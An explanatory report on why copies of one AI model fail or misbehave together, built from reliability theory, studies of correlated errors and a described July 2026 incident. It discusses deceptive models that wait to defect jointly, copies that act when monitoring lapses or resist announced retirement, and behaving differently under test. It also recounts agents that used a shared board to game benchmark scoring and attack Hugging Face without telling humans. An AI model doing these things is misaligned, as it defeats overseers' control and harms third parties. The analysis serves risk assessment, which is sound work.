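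Joseph also objected that Knight and Leveson counted a vote as failed whenever a majority of versions failed, even if their wrong answers differed and so could not outvote the right one. Knight and Leveson replied that a system has failed if it gives no answer when one is needed. Joseph's objection has some merit where disagreement leads to a safe response, as it did on the A310, but it doesn't make the failures independent.

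The experiments don't show how strong the dependence would be in large programs written by professional teams, and Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the one problem they had studied. But anyone who multiplies the versions' failure rates to get a joint rate has to show that the failures are independent, which may be impossible for very reliable systems. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify the independence assumption at such levels. If two versions each fail once in 100,000 inputs, independence implies a joint failure once in 10 billion. By the rule of three, showing that the joint rate is no higher would take about 30 billion inputs without a joint failure.

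### Why separate work does not produce independent failures

Eckhardt and Lee's explanation is that some inputs are harder than others, so programs can fail together even if their programmers do not influence one another. Of all the programs that might have been written to a specification, let θ(x) be the proportion that fail on input x. A program drawn at random from this population fails on x with probability θ(x). Two programs drawn separately both fail on x with probability θ(x)², because the draws are independent once the input is fixed.

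In use, the input varies too. Averaged over the inputs that arrive, one program fails with probability E[θ] and two fail together with probability E[θ²]. The algebra is the same as for a fleet whose failure rate is uncertain, and gives

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ).

If the two failures are treated as independent, multiplying their probabilities gives E[θ]². This underestimates the chance that both fail by the variance of θ, which measures how much difficulty varies across inputs. Eckhardt and Lee proved that the failures are independent only if θ is the same for practically every input, which they thought unlikely in most applications.

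Suppose that 1% of inputs are difficult, that 90% of programs fail on each difficult input, and that none fails on the rest. A program then fails on an average of 0.9% of inputs. If failures were independent, two programs would fail together on 0.9% × 0.9%, or 0.0081%, of inputs. They actually fail together on 0.9² × 1%, or 0.81%, which is 100 times as often. This is because programs fail only on difficult inputs, so when one fails, the other has a 90% chance of failing too.

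Even mild variation in difficulty between inputs matters when a system has to be very reliable. In an illustrative case from Eckhardt and Lee, no program fails on about 99% of inputs, and only 10% of programs fail on the hardest ones. If the failures were independent, a majority vote among five programs would bring the failure probability below one in a billion. Because difficulty varies, it takes 17 programs to get there.

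Voting can also raise the failure rate. In the example with a difficult 1% of inputs, a single program fails on 0.9% of all inputs, but a majority of three fails on 0.97%. Most programs are wrong on a difficult input, so the majority is usually wrong too, and adding voters pushes the failure rate towards 1%. If instead only 10% of programs fail on a difficult input, and such inputs make up 9% of the total, a single program still fails on 0.9% of all inputs, but a majority of three fails on only about 0.25%. A designer who knows only the average failure rate cannot tell which of these situations applies.

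### Copies of one model on the same input

The same formula applies to an AI model that produces its output by random sampling. Here θ(x) is the chance that one instance fails on input x, which is the elicitation probability that Jones and colleagues measured for single queries. Two instances given the same input both fail with probability E[θ²]. If the model fails 90% of the time on 1% of inputs and never on the rest, this probability is 0.81%, and the intraclass correlation is about 0.9.

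If the two instances receive separately drawn inputs and the assessor already knows how the model behaves, it is correct to multiply their failure probabilities, which gives a 0.0081% chance that both fail. The shared weights make the same inputs dangerous for every copy, so whether the copies fail together depends on whether they receive those inputs together.

The inputs need not match word for word. An instance editing code and another answering letters may both have a high θ if each reads a document containing the same trigger.

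For software teams, the formula describes an average over programs that might have been written. Any two actual programs each either always fail or never fail on a given input, and Eckhardt and Lee note that their failures might not overlap at all. Sampled copies of a model are less likely to avoid overlap this way, because each run is a fresh draw from the same probabilities. If the developer turns off the randomness, θ(x) becomes 0 or 1 for every input, and the copies all fail on the same inputs, just as two copies of an ordinary program would.

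This limits what a developer can gain by asking a model the same question several times, or by having one copy check another. Repetition removes errors that come from an unlucky sample, but it does little about inputs the model nearly always gets wrong.

### Deliberate diversity

Variation in difficulty does harm because the two programs find the same inputs difficult. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to versions that different methods produce. Suppose method A gives programs with a difficulty function θ_A and method B gives programs with θ_B. One program of each kind will fail together with probability

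E[θ_A θ_B] = E[θ_A]E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The covariance replaces the variance. Unlike a variance, it can be negative if the inputs that are hard for one method are easy for the other. Littlewood and Miller therefore concluded that two diverse versions could in theory do better than independent ones.

Suppose each of two methods produces programs that fail 90% of the time on 1% of inputs and never on the rest. If both methods have the same difficult inputs, a pair of programs, one from each method, fails together on 0.81% of all inputs. If they have no difficult inputs in common, the pair never fails together. If they share a tenth of their difficult inputs, the pair fails together on 0.081% of all inputs. That is much lower than 0.81%, but still ten times the 0.0081% predicted by multiplying the two programs' overall failure rates.

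Two programs built by different methods, A and B, are no more likely to fail together than the average for a pair built by A and a pair built by B. This is because (θ_A − θ_B)² is never negative, so E[θ_A θ_B] is at most the average of E[θ_A²] and E[θ_B²]. A mixed pair can still do worse than two programs from the better method, so pairing a strong checker with a weak one for the sake of variety may be a mistake. For systems that need two out of three versions to work, Littlewood and Miller found no simple rule for allocating methods without assuming conditions that nobody could verify in practice.

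Interest in N-version programming has revived because language models make extra versions of a program easy to produce. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) describes people starting to experiment with many programs written to one specification. If the same model writes all of them, however, the same inputs are hard for every version. Using a different model for some versions might reduce this overlap, but the size of the reduction would have to be measured.

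The shared cause may also lie outside the models. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (He and Yu, 2026) analyses systems in which several AI reviewers must approve an action. If three different models all read one corrupted data feed, that single fault can lead all three to approve the wrong action. Adding reviewers does not raise the number of faults needed for a wrong approval if the required number of approvals stays the same. Three copies of one model that consult separate data sources would be better protected against a bad feed, though still exposed to a fault in the model. The paper proves theorems about which reviewers a fault can reach and does not measure how often reviewers fail. Its results show that a developer has to decide which shared cause to remove when choosing diverse reviewers or data sources.

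### A fleet of cars in a power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut off electricity to about a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights across the city went dark. Waymo's driverless taxis stopped at junctions and blocked other traffic. One resident told Fortune (2025) that five of them were crowding the junction outside his home. Mission Local (2025) reported that Waymo suspended its service that evening and resumed it the next afternoon.

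The cars failed together for shared reasons rather than through coincidental faults. Waymo's software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but a car occasionally asks for a confirmation check before it proceeds, according to the company's statement in Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025). Hoodline (2025), summarizing Waymo's explanation, describes a backlog of these requests. The power cut also disrupted mobile phone networks, and Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) highlights the danger when many robotaxis lose contact with their remote helpers at once.

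A request for help that is harmless from one car can become a problem when a whole fleet makes it at once. Suppose 1,000 cars each need one minute of help a day, at random times. On average, fewer than one car needs help at any moment, and a staff of ten would hardly ever have a queue. If a power cut makes all 1,000 cars ask within the same few minutes, the staff need about 100 minutes to answer them. Each car makes as many requests as on any other day, but the last cars to get help block a junction for more than an hour and a half.

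The cars shared a disposition (to ask when in doubt) and a trigger (the dark lights), but they also depended on a common pool of helpers, so each car's request could lengthen the wait for others. The beta-factor model leaves out this kind of contact between instances, which can happen without the cars exchanging any messages. A fleet of AI agents that refer doubtful actions to human reviewers has the same weakness as the cars.

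Waymo said its cars successfully handled 7,000 dark signals that day. This suggests that the software usually worked as intended, but we can't calculate a failure rate without a matching count of failures. The figure is also a poor guide to the next large outage, because the number of cars making requests at once matters more than the share that make them. Waymo responded by planning a software update for the entire fleet. Shared software can spread a correction to every car as well as a weakness.

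### From pumps to models

The engineers' experience applies most directly to latent faults, which every copy has but which do no harm until something triggers them. A harmful disposition can be such a fault. An assessor who finds it in one instance should assume that the others have it too, as the NRC does with a deficient component, and should not count additional copies as backups.

AI copies are less like identical parts in what triggers their failures. Pumps don't affect whether a flood occurs, but an AI agent acts on what it reads, so it may help create the circumstances in which other instances fail. Its harmful behaviour may also appear mainly in situations where that behaviour would succeed, which is not true of a faulty valve. Reliability models that treat shared causes as random outside shocks would leave out both possibilities.

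When operators start a pump as a test, it runs or fails for much the same physical reasons as in an emergency. Littlewood and colleagues stress that a test record can predict a program's reliability only if the test inputs are statistically representative of those in actual use. A language model's input may contain signs that it is part of a test, and the model's behaviour can depend on those signs. θ could then be close to zero on every test input but high in deployment for all the copies at once, and more tests of the same kind would not reveal the difference.

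## Why would copies of one model make the same choice?

A slip is a harmful output that the model rarely gives and that a copy produces by chance through random sampling. A systematic choice is the output the model favours in a given situation. If 1,000 copies face the same decision, nearly all will make the same systematic choice, but hardly any will make the same slip.

An investigator with a full record of one harmful session can often tell whether the act was a slip or a systematic choice by restoring the text up to the decision and running the model from there 100 times. A slip with a probability of 1 in 22,000 will almost certainly not recur in those runs, while a systematic choice will recur in most of them. Some acts fall in between, with a probability of, say, 20%.

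Slips can still do harm. If a million copies each face a decision on which the model slips once in 22,000 times, about 45 will slip. But the slips are independent once the situation is known, so the scaling formula handles them correctly.

### When randomness matters

At each step, a language model computes a score, called a logit, for every fragment of text that could come next. The softmax rule turns these scores into probabilities. If option i has logit zᵢ, its probability is

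e^(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/T),

where T is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the sampling is. With only two options, and a gap of d between their logits, the less favoured option has probability 1/(1 + e^(d/T)). At a temperature of 1, this falls quickly as the gap grows.

| Logit gap (T = 1) | Probability of the less favoured option | Expected number choosing it among 10,000 copies | Chance that two copies choose alike |
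|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5,000 | 50% |
| 1 | 27% | 2,689 | 61% |
| 2 | 12% | 1,192 | 79% |
| 5 | 0.67% | 67 | 98.7% |
| 10 | 1 in 22,000 | 0.45 | 99.99% |

Randomness therefore makes copies differ only when the model is close to indifferent. Raising the temperature to 2 halves the effective gap, so a gap of 10 behaves like a gap of 5. Lowering it to 0.5 doubles the effective gap from 10 to 20, and the less favoured option's chance drops to about 1 in 485 million.

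A model usually generates a long stretch of reasoning before it acts, and copies can diverge during that reasoning. Suppose each copy has a 30% chance of writing, early on, that some old files look unimportant. Copies that write this then favour deleting the files by a gap of 10, and the others favour keeping them by the same gap. About 30% of the copies will delete the files, although hardly any copy is close to indifferent when it acts. The near-unanimity in the table's last row applies to copies that have the same text in their context, including their own reasoning.

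### Acting when success looks likely

The gap can also depend on what a copy believes about its situation. Suppose a model favours a forbidden action only when it estimates the chance of success at above 90%, and each percentage point in that estimate moves the logit gap by 1. If copies estimate 80%, about one in 22,000 acts. At 90%, half of them act, and at 95%, more than 99% do.

On an ordinary day, each copy in a fleet of 10,000 might estimate its chance of success at 50%, and it would be very rare for any of them to act. If a lapse in monitoring raises every copy's estimate to 95% on one day in 10,000, about 9,930 copies act that day. Each copy's average chance of acting is close to 1 in 10,000 a day, as in the three fleets compared earlier, but the failures would follow almost the same pattern as in the all-or-none fleet.

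A model could behave this way even if nobody wrote such a rule. It would be enough for the copies' choices to depend on how likely they think success is, and for the copies to judge that likelihood similarly.

### Sources of agreement

Copies of one model share the same weights, so they have the same probabilities for the same text and the same errors of judgement. Ten burglars looking at one house will judge its alarm differently, and the most reckless may go first and get caught, which warns the owner. If a model overrates its chances, all its copies will overrate them equally, so there may be no especially reckless copy whose early failure would warn people.

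Copies with the same weights also end up in the same situation, largely because developers give thousands of instances the same instructions, tools and scaffolding (the software that feeds text to a model and carries out its actions). If one tool has permissions that are too broad, every copy that uses it has the same opportunity to misuse them.

A change to shared instructions can also shift every copy's logits at once. Suppose a new sentence urging the model to finish its task whatever happens moves the gap between two options' logits by 3 towards a forbidden shortcut. If the permitted route's logit was 5 higher before the change, the share of copies taking the shortcut rises from 0.67% to 12%. If it was 12 higher, the share rises from about 6 in a million to about 120 in a million. A developer who tests the sentence on tasks where the model strongly favours one option could easily miss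 its effect on closer decisions.

A shared event can lead copies working on unrelated tasks to make the same choice at about the same time. For example, the developer might announce that it will soon retire the model. If the model has any disposition to resist replacement, every copy that reads the news would have the same new reason to act soon, whether it is booking travel or testing software. Copies without access to the news would not respond, so the number that act together depends on how many can see the announcement.

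When copies communicate, one copy's slip can become a systematic choice. With a gap of 10, the chance that at least one copy in 10,000 slips is about 36%. If that copy posts its reasoning where the others read it, and the post makes the forbidden action look normal, they may come to favour the action too. The rate of slips then determines how often this starts, and the others' response to the post determines how far it spreads. Communication can also reduce agreement, because copies can divide up work or report each other's misconduct.

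### Reasoning about one's twins

Copies might also act together because each expects the others to reason as it does. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter called a related idea superrationality. He illustrated it in 1983 with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players choose, without communicating, whether to cooperate or defect. In his version, each player gets $3 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $5 and the other gets nothing.

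The standard argument favours defection because it pays more whatever the other player does. A defector gets $5 instead of $3 if the other player cooperates, and $1 instead of nothing if the other player defects. Hofstadter replied that if both players are perfectly rational and know it, they will reach the same conclusion, so they will either both cooperate or both defect, and they earn more if both cooperate. When he put the game to 20 friends, each playing against all the others, 14 defected and 6 cooperated.

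Copies of one model have much better reason to expect agreement than Hofstadter's friends did. Let q be the probability a copy assigns to its twin making the same choice. A copy that treats its own choice as evidence about its twin's expects 3q dollars from cooperating and q + 5(1 − q) from defecting. Cooperating looks better when q is above 5/7, or about 71%. Critics object that one copy's choice doesn't cause the other's, so the correlation between them should not count as a reason to cooperate.

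An assessor doesn't need to settle this dispute, because two copies that both accept the standard argument will also make the same choice, which is to defect. Superrational reasoning changes which choice the copies share, and this matters most when an action is worthwhile only if many copies take it.

Suppose a forbidden action succeeds if at least 50 copies attempt it, and a lone copy would be caught. A copy that thinks each of 10,000 others has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of acting expects about one other to act, so it has good reason to hold back. A copy that expects the others to decide as it does can expect thousands to act if it acts, even without communicating with them. But it must believe that the others face the same decision at about the same time, which a shared event could make plausible, and it must have a goal that their success would serve. Whether a particular model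 reasons this way is an empirical question, and a model trained mostly on human writing might reason more like Hofstadter's friends.

### What pulls copies apart

Sampling leads copies to make different choices when the model is close to indifferent, either about the action itself or about an earlier step in its reasoning. Different contexts can also lead copies to make different choices, even when the model has a strong preference in each context. A copy that has just read a warning from a security team may estimate its chances of success quite differently from a copy that has been summarising recipes.

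In the example with the 90% threshold, suppose the copies' estimates vary around the fleet's average with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. When the average is 80%, about 3% of copies act instead of one in 22,000. When it is 95%, about 83% act instead of more than 99%. This variation makes the shift from almost no copies acting to almost all of them acting less abrupt, and may give the developer some early failures to notice. The share of copies that act still rises steeply as the average estimate rises.

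Memory can make these differences last. Some agents keep notes from one session to the next, so two copies that started out alike may accumulate notes about different instructions, acquaintances and grievances. If they write to a shared store of notes, however, they can influence each other through it, and their choices may become more alike.

Fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of examples, changes a model's weights, so the result is strictly a new model, not a copy. But a company may fine-tune one base model for dozens of products. In the long-running argument about how similar advanced AI systems will be, one of the main points is whether those products would still share a harmful disposition.

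### Would the systems defect together?

When GPT-3 was still the usual example of a large language model, Evan Hubinger, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued that advanced AI systems in use at the same time would be similar. He was mainly interested in alignment, meaning whether a system pursues what its developers intend, and he expected these systems to all be about equally aligned or misaligned.

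His reasons were largely economic. Training an advanced model costs far more than running it, so whoever has trained one can afford to run many copies. Most other organisations will find it cheaper to buy access than to train a rival, and they will adapt the model to new jobs by fine-tuning. Those that compete, such as governments worried about relying on a foreign system, will copy a method that has already worked, because a failed training run is expensive. Developers will also use early systems to help build later ones, which may inherit the early systems' alignment, good or bad. More reckless developers will eventually be able to afford such systems, but by then the leading models will be well ahead of theirs.

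Deceptive AI systems behave well in training while hiding other goals. Hubinger concluded that these systems are more dangerous if they all have the same goals. A deceptive AI might act too early, and so give people a warning, if it thought it might lose its chance by waiting, perhaps because a rival AI with different goals might act first. Systems with the same goals don't pose that threat to each other, so they can wait until they can defect together and leave no chance of recovery.

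A reader replied that "homogeneous" means little unless one specifies how the systems are alike. He expected systems to share algorithms but be fine-tuned on different data, and he thought that alignment depends heavily on fine-tuning. He still expected most systems to end up similarly aligned, but he attributed this to people's work on aligning them rather than to the shared algorithms.

Hubinger answered that the amount of fine-tuning matters only up to a point. Once a system is general enough, fine-tuning it for a job mostly specifies which task to do. He thought a system with a hidden goal would usually keep that goal. The fine-tuning that produces the general system would have larger effects, but he expected different developers to do it in much the same way.

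This part of the dispute matters when an assessor has to decide whether a coding agent and a customer service agent built on one base model belong to the same fleet. It hardly arises for copies with identical weights. Hubinger's answer assumes that a future system will have a fairly stable goal that ordinary fine-tuning does not change, though he said he was quite uncertain about that.

The reader's objection about coordination applies to exact copies too. He pointed out that humans are structurally very similar and still fail to coordinate or reach bargains. Even identical systems can come into conflict if they have indexical preferences, meaning preferences that refer to whoever holds them. Two copies that each want "my task" to finish first have the same disposition and may make the same choice, such as seizing the last free processor, but they would then get in each other's way. Identical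 choices are therefore not enough for a joint attack, although they can be enough to overload something that all the copies use.

Hubinger accepted that AI systems may have indexical preferences, at least when their users have them. He still expected the systems to be much more alike than humans are, and thought copies could cooperate fairly well despite such preferences. He thought the worst bargaining problems would arise between aligned and misaligned systems, but he didn't expect the two to exist at the same time.

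They also disagreed about warnings. The reader thought a group of systems would go through a stage of clumsy, detectable deception unless its abilities jumped suddenly. He listed several ways a warning could still arise, including a bad plan that fails and a researcher who demonstrates the deception. Hubinger replied that the systems could skip this stage without a sudden jump, because systems that coordinate are less likely to bungle an attempt, and systems that expect successors with similar goals have less reason to act before being replaced. Another participant compared the systems to a mutinous crew, whose discontent grows gradually but who keep quiet until enough sailors have joined.

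The mutiny comparison shows that Hubinger's scenario is possible, but it depends on the crew judging their strength correctly. Copies that share an error about their chances could all attempt something hopeless on the same day. The reader also pointed out that an AI could give a warning by attempting something less ambitious than taking over the world. For example, it could embezzle money from a company, and it might have no reason to wait for the other copies before doing so.

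### Are failures systematic?

Hubinger's scenario requires copies that pursue the same unintended goal consistently. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested how consistent models' errors are. They divided error into two parts,

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the error in a model's average behaviour, and variance measures how far individual attempts scatter around that average. Statisticians usually estimate both by training a model several times. Hägele and colleagues instead ran one fixed model repeatedly on the same task, generally at least 30 times, so their variance measures differences between copies. They call the share of total error due to variance "error-incoherence", which ranges from 0 when every error is consistent to 1 when every error is inconsistent.

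The measure has a simple meaning for copies when a task has a pass/fail result. Suppose a copy fails a certain test with probability θ. Its mean squared error is θ, the squared bias is θ², and the variance is θ(1 − θ). Over many tests that count equally, the error-incoherence is

1 − E[θ²]/E[θ].

The fraction is the chance that a second copy fails a test that the first copy failed. So an error-incoherence of 0.8 would mean that when one copy fails a test, another has an 80% chance of passing it. If the model fails 90% of the time on a few hard inputs and never on the others, as in the earlier example, the error-incoherence is 0.1.

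Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the openly available Qwen3 models, with up to 32 billion parameters. Newer systems have since overtaken all of these. The tasks included answering multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, fixing real software problems, and answering questions about safety. For the software problems, the researchers recorded which automatic tests each attempt passed, which gives a pass/fail measure of the kind just described. They used a different measure of error for the multiple-choice questions and found similar patterns with two alternatives to it.

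Errors became more incoherent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This could be partly because harder questions take longer, so Hägele and colleagues also compared attempts at the same question, splitting them by median length. The longer attempts were substantially more incoherent, although the two groups had similar accuracy.

Model size had a less uniform effect. In the Qwen3 family, larger models made fewer errors on all groups of questions. Their remaining errors became more consistent on easy questions but less consistent on the hardest ones, though the latter trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small models to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Making these models larger reduced bias much faster than variance. The models appeared to learn the right objective before they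 learned to pursue it reliably over many steps.

o4-mini answered each science question 320 times. As expected, averaging its answers reduced the variance in proportion to the number of answers in each average, up to 32, but the bias stayed the same. Hägele and colleagues note that averaging is often impractical for an agent acting in the world because the agent usually can't reset the situation and try again.

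Hägele and colleagues conclude that capable AI systems doing hard tasks are more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to consistently pursue a wrong goal. If so, copies given the same hard task would often fail in different ways, and the kind of coordinated defection Hubinger described would be less likely. But the experiments mostly measured mistakes on tasks with known right answers, and they believe the training objectives for these tasks were not seriously wrong. They worry that where developers reward the wrong thing, the resulting bias would dominate as models improve, because the other sources of error would shrink.

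### Incoherent failures can still be widespread

Failures across a fleet can be correlated even when error-incoherence, the share of error that comes from variance, is high. Suppose a trigger raises every copy's chance of failing from zero to 30%. Among 10,000 copies, about 3,000 will fail on the day it appears. Variance still accounts for 70% of the error, because another copy facing the same trigger would probably pass. Even if each copy fails in a different way, that many failures at once could overwhelm the staff who have to repair the damage.

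Error-incoherence can also be high when copies share a rare but disastrous failure. Suppose copies fail 1% of the time in almost every situation, usually harmlessly, but in one situation in 10,000 every copy does the same disastrous thing. The error-incoherence is then 98%. Without the ordinary mistakes it would be 0, although the disaster would be just as likely. The measure mostly reflects common errors, so it can be a poor guide to the risk from many copies, which may depend on very rare ones.

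In *The Blind Spot in AI Safety*, Kinne (2026) accepts that models' output varies more on complex tasks but rejects the conclusions drawn for governance. She objects that Hägele and colleagues measure consistency against benchmark answers, which are unavailable in many of the changing situations where organisations use AI. She is most concerned about "epistemic drift", in which a model stays consistent and passes its checks while its output gradually departs from reality. Kinne founded a venture that sells a method for detecting such drift, so she has a commercial interest in the problem.

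Kinne's objection is strongest where nobody knows the right answer. If an assessor did know it, a consistent departure from it would appear in the decomposition as bias, so the method can in principle detect drift. Kinne also reads the paper as advising organisations to prevent accidents rather than constrain misaligned goals. But the paper also calls for more work on wrongly specified goals and on reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in training by unintended means.

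Kinne offers no measurements of drift in language models. Her main evidence is a study of nearly 1,000 AI medical devices cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration, in which 43% of recalls came within a year of authorisation. Early recalls show that clearance missed some problems, but they don't show that the devices' output drifted. Her proposed mechanism is still relevant to copies, because she expects updates and further training to cause drift. If an update makes a model's answers less accurate, every copy running the new weights makes the same error, and comparing the copies will not reveal it.

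## How often do copies of one model fail or misbehave together?

When copies of one model work on the same task, they fail together far more often than they would if their failures were independent. Two experiments from 2026 measured the difference. Harmful choices by copies working on different tasks are harder to study, and most of the evidence comes from incidents in July 2026, when AI agents taking cybersecurity tests went after real targets.

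### Two copies on one mission

In the main experiment in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, two agents failed together on 36.3% of missions, whereas multiplying their separate failure rates predicted 14.6%. The experiment covered 18,000 missions, in each of which one agent did part of the job and then handed over to a second. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance and varied whether the two agents ran on the same model, on different models, or on models from different vendors. A fixed program scored the results rather than a language model, whose blind spots could have made the agents' failures look more alike than they were.

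The same-model pair consisted of two copies of mistral-small-24b, a fairly small model. On missions where at least one copy failed, both failed 90.0% of the time. For independent copies with the same failure rates, that figure would have been about 24%. The correlation between the two copies' outcomes was 0.916. The published figures imply that each copy failed on about 38% of missions, and that when a given copy failed, the other had about a 95% chance of failing too.

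The researchers counted an agent as failing if it broke any of its hard rules. In the framework they used, these rules include requirements for the work and limits on the agent's authority, such as which tools it may use and how much it may spend. The 90% may therefore include some cases where agents exceeded their authority, as well as ordinary mistakes.

The handoff complicates the result because it is a form of contact. If the first agent passes on bad work, the second may fail because of it, whatever model it runs on. To address this, the researchers kept the handoff but changed the second agent's model, and the association between the failures dropped significantly. It also dropped in two other arrangements of agents, tested as secondary work, in all six comparisons. The handoff therefore can't be the whole explanation, but it could still account for some of the 90%, as could missions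 that are hard for any model.

Changing the model might also have altered the whole system in a way unrelated to shared blind spots. To check for this, the researchers left a same-model pair unchanged in every version of the experiment. They compared this pair across versions 15 times and found no significant difference.

Choosing the second model from a different vendor brought no significant further reduction once the models differed. The researchers had predicted that it would, and they reported that the prediction failed. A null result doesn't prove that the vendor never matters, but a developer who picks a checker from another vendor can't assume it will be more independent than a different model from the same vendor.

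Measures of overlap can also mislead when agents fail at different rates. Suppose one agent fails on 40% of missions and a better one fails on 4%, all of them missions on which the first also fails. The better agent never fails alone, yet both fail on only 10% of the missions where either does, which is the highest overlap possible at those failure rates. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* found that such measures can reverse the apparent order of two conditions, so it also reported the odds ratio, which does not have this ceiling. For the two copies, the odds that one failed were about 780 times as high when the other had failed as when it had not.

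Systems that don't share a model can also make correlated errors. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* describes work by McDonnell and colleagues on three agents that used different conventional machine-learning methods to sort cases, such as possible computer intrusions. The agents erred together 3.53 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent, and the correlation was 0.612. The tasks differ too much to compare 0.612 directly with 0.916.

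### Three copies reading one teammate

Beaumaster and Schrater (2026) found in *Smart Alone, Blind Together* that teaming several copies of a model improves reliability much less than it would if the copies made mistakes independently. They tested five language models, four from Anthropic's Claude family and one from OpenAI, on working out what teammates believe or intend.

One setting used to study this was Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and depend on each other's hints. Teams use conventions about what a hint means, so a player has to work out which convention a teammate follows. If one player misreads a teammate, another who reads them correctly can often make up for it. The team does worst when all the players observing that teammate make the same mistake.

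Beaumaster and Schrater therefore measured how often all three observers misread a teammate they had some evidence about. The table's last column shows the chance that all three copies are wrong divided by the chance that one is.

| Model | One copy is wrong | All three are wrong | All three, if independent | Chance that the other two are wrong when one is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 32% | 16% | 3.4% | 50% |
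| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11% | 9% | 0.15% | about 80% |

A single copy of Claude Opus 5.5 is wrong about a third as often as a single copy of GPT-5.4-mini. If copies erred independently, the rate at which three copies are all wrong would fall by a factor of more than 20 from the weaker model to the stronger one, but it falls by less than half. Three copies of GPT-5.4-mini are all wrong about five times as often as independence predicts, and three copies of Claude Opus 5.5 about 60 times as often. In terms of how often they are all wrong, three copies of GPT-5.4-mini are equivalent to about 1.6 independent observers with the same individual error rate, and three copies of Claude Opus 5.5 to about 1.1.

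The stronger model seems to make mainly fewer scattered errors, while the errors that all its copies share remain. Hägele and colleagues saw the same pattern on easy questions, but not on the hardest ones. The two models in the table also come from different developers, so they differ in more than size and accuracy. The comparison of copies with what independence would predict was a registered prediction for the Claude models but exploratory for GPT-5.4-mini.

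Beaumaster and Schrater also used games to test whether shared errors do more damage than the same number of independent ones. In Hanabi they generally did, as expected in a game where teammates can cover for each other. When the rules allowed only one fatal mistake, a single misreading could end the game. Shared errors should help in that version because they leave more games with no error at all. Beaumaster and Schrater predicted a net gain, but the two effects cancelled out. Of the paper's 73 registered predictions, 48 held and 21 failed, so its theory is a useful guide to direction but not always to the outcome. Human readers also tended to be wrong together, though less strongly.

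Neither experiment gives a value of ρ for a fleet. In both, the copies faced the same mission or the same teammate, so the results mostly reflect how much difficulty varies from one input to another, which Eckhardt and Lee's difficulty function describes. A fleet's copies usually have different tasks, so their correlation may ordinarily be far below 0.9. The experiments also concern failures that happen 11% to 38% of the time, and some of these, such as misreading a hint, are mistakes rather than choices to do harm. An assessor of catastrophic risk cares about acts that may never have occurred.

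### Seven hundred agents

*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* says that the February 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, an assessment by a large group of experts led by Yoshua Bengio, lists correlated failure among agents on the same base model as a known concern. In July 2026, OpenAI had a case of this that was far larger than any earlier experiment.

The case began with ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into software through one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden string as proof. From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on these tasks, using several models, and intended each agent to work in isolation. Staff from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, later spent six days at OpenAI investigating. They published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior,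 reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

Many of the tasks were impossible. The benchmark's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs cannot be broken through the specified flaw. Late on 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible found a place on an internal server where other agents could read what it wrote, and posted a request for ideas. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were using this message board. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, most of them about ways to get a passing score without solving the task.

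On 11 July, some of these agents began attacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. About 700 took part. Most were looking for information about how ExploitGym's scoring worked. They often noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside the task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but this rarely stopped them. One wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

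At least one agent refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious. Another continued the attack but would not restart or delete Hugging Face's machines. METR searched about 1,300 transcripts for agents that thought of telling a human what was going on. It found between three and six, and none of them told one.

### Why the average rate misleads

METR does not give the exact number of agents launched. If it was 30,000, 2.3% of them joined the attack, but the rate differed greatly between groups.

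| Group of agents | Share that joined the attack |
|---|---|
| All agents launched (if 30,000) | 2.3% |
| Agents that used the board between 8 and 13 July | about 58% |
| Agents active on the board for at least four hours before the attack | over 90% |

Suppose a developer took the 2.3% as a per-instance failure probability and launched another 30,000 agents. The independent-trial calculation would predict 700 attackers, with a standard deviation of about 26. The actual number might well be close to zero if no agent found a way to reach the others. The number could exceed 27,000 if every agent had access to such a board and they responded as the 533 agents in the last row did. Both outcomes are compatible with what happened in July, but the calculation would treat them as extremely unlikely.

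The average rate of 2.3% would also mislead a tester, who would expect about 12 attackers among 500 agents. If the tester ran the agents one at a time, none would find a board with other agents on it, so the tester might see no attackers and conclude that the model was safe.

The attack was also concentrated in time. At least 100 of the 700 agents joined in a single hour on the morning of 11 July. If all 700 had joined at random times over the seven days METR examined, an average of about four would have joined each hour.

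This concentration followed from a few discoveries. One agent found working Hugging Face credentials on 10 July, and early the next morning it found a way to make the company's servers release files. Another agent confirmed that the method worked and told the board, and hundreds of agents changed their plans. For estimating how often such attacks begin, July is closer to one event than to 700.

One weakness of the table's first row is that METR's transcripts provide little evidence about agents that never found the board. OpenAI selected the transcripts mainly for board use, so almost all of them come from agents that had used it. The agents in the last row were not a random sample either, since an agent that looks for ways to cheat is more likely to find a board about cheating. Some of the difference between 2.3% and 90% may therefore come from differences that already existed between the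 agents' situations.

### What the trigger, the contact and the disposition each contributed

The impossible tasks triggered the misbehavior by giving agents a reason to look for a way around the rules. Many of the routes they tried led towards the server where the board was. But an impossible task alone was not enough to make an agent use the board. If OpenAI used the benchmark's tasks evenly, 9,000 to 12,000 of 30,000 agents would have had one, yet only about 1,200 used the board.

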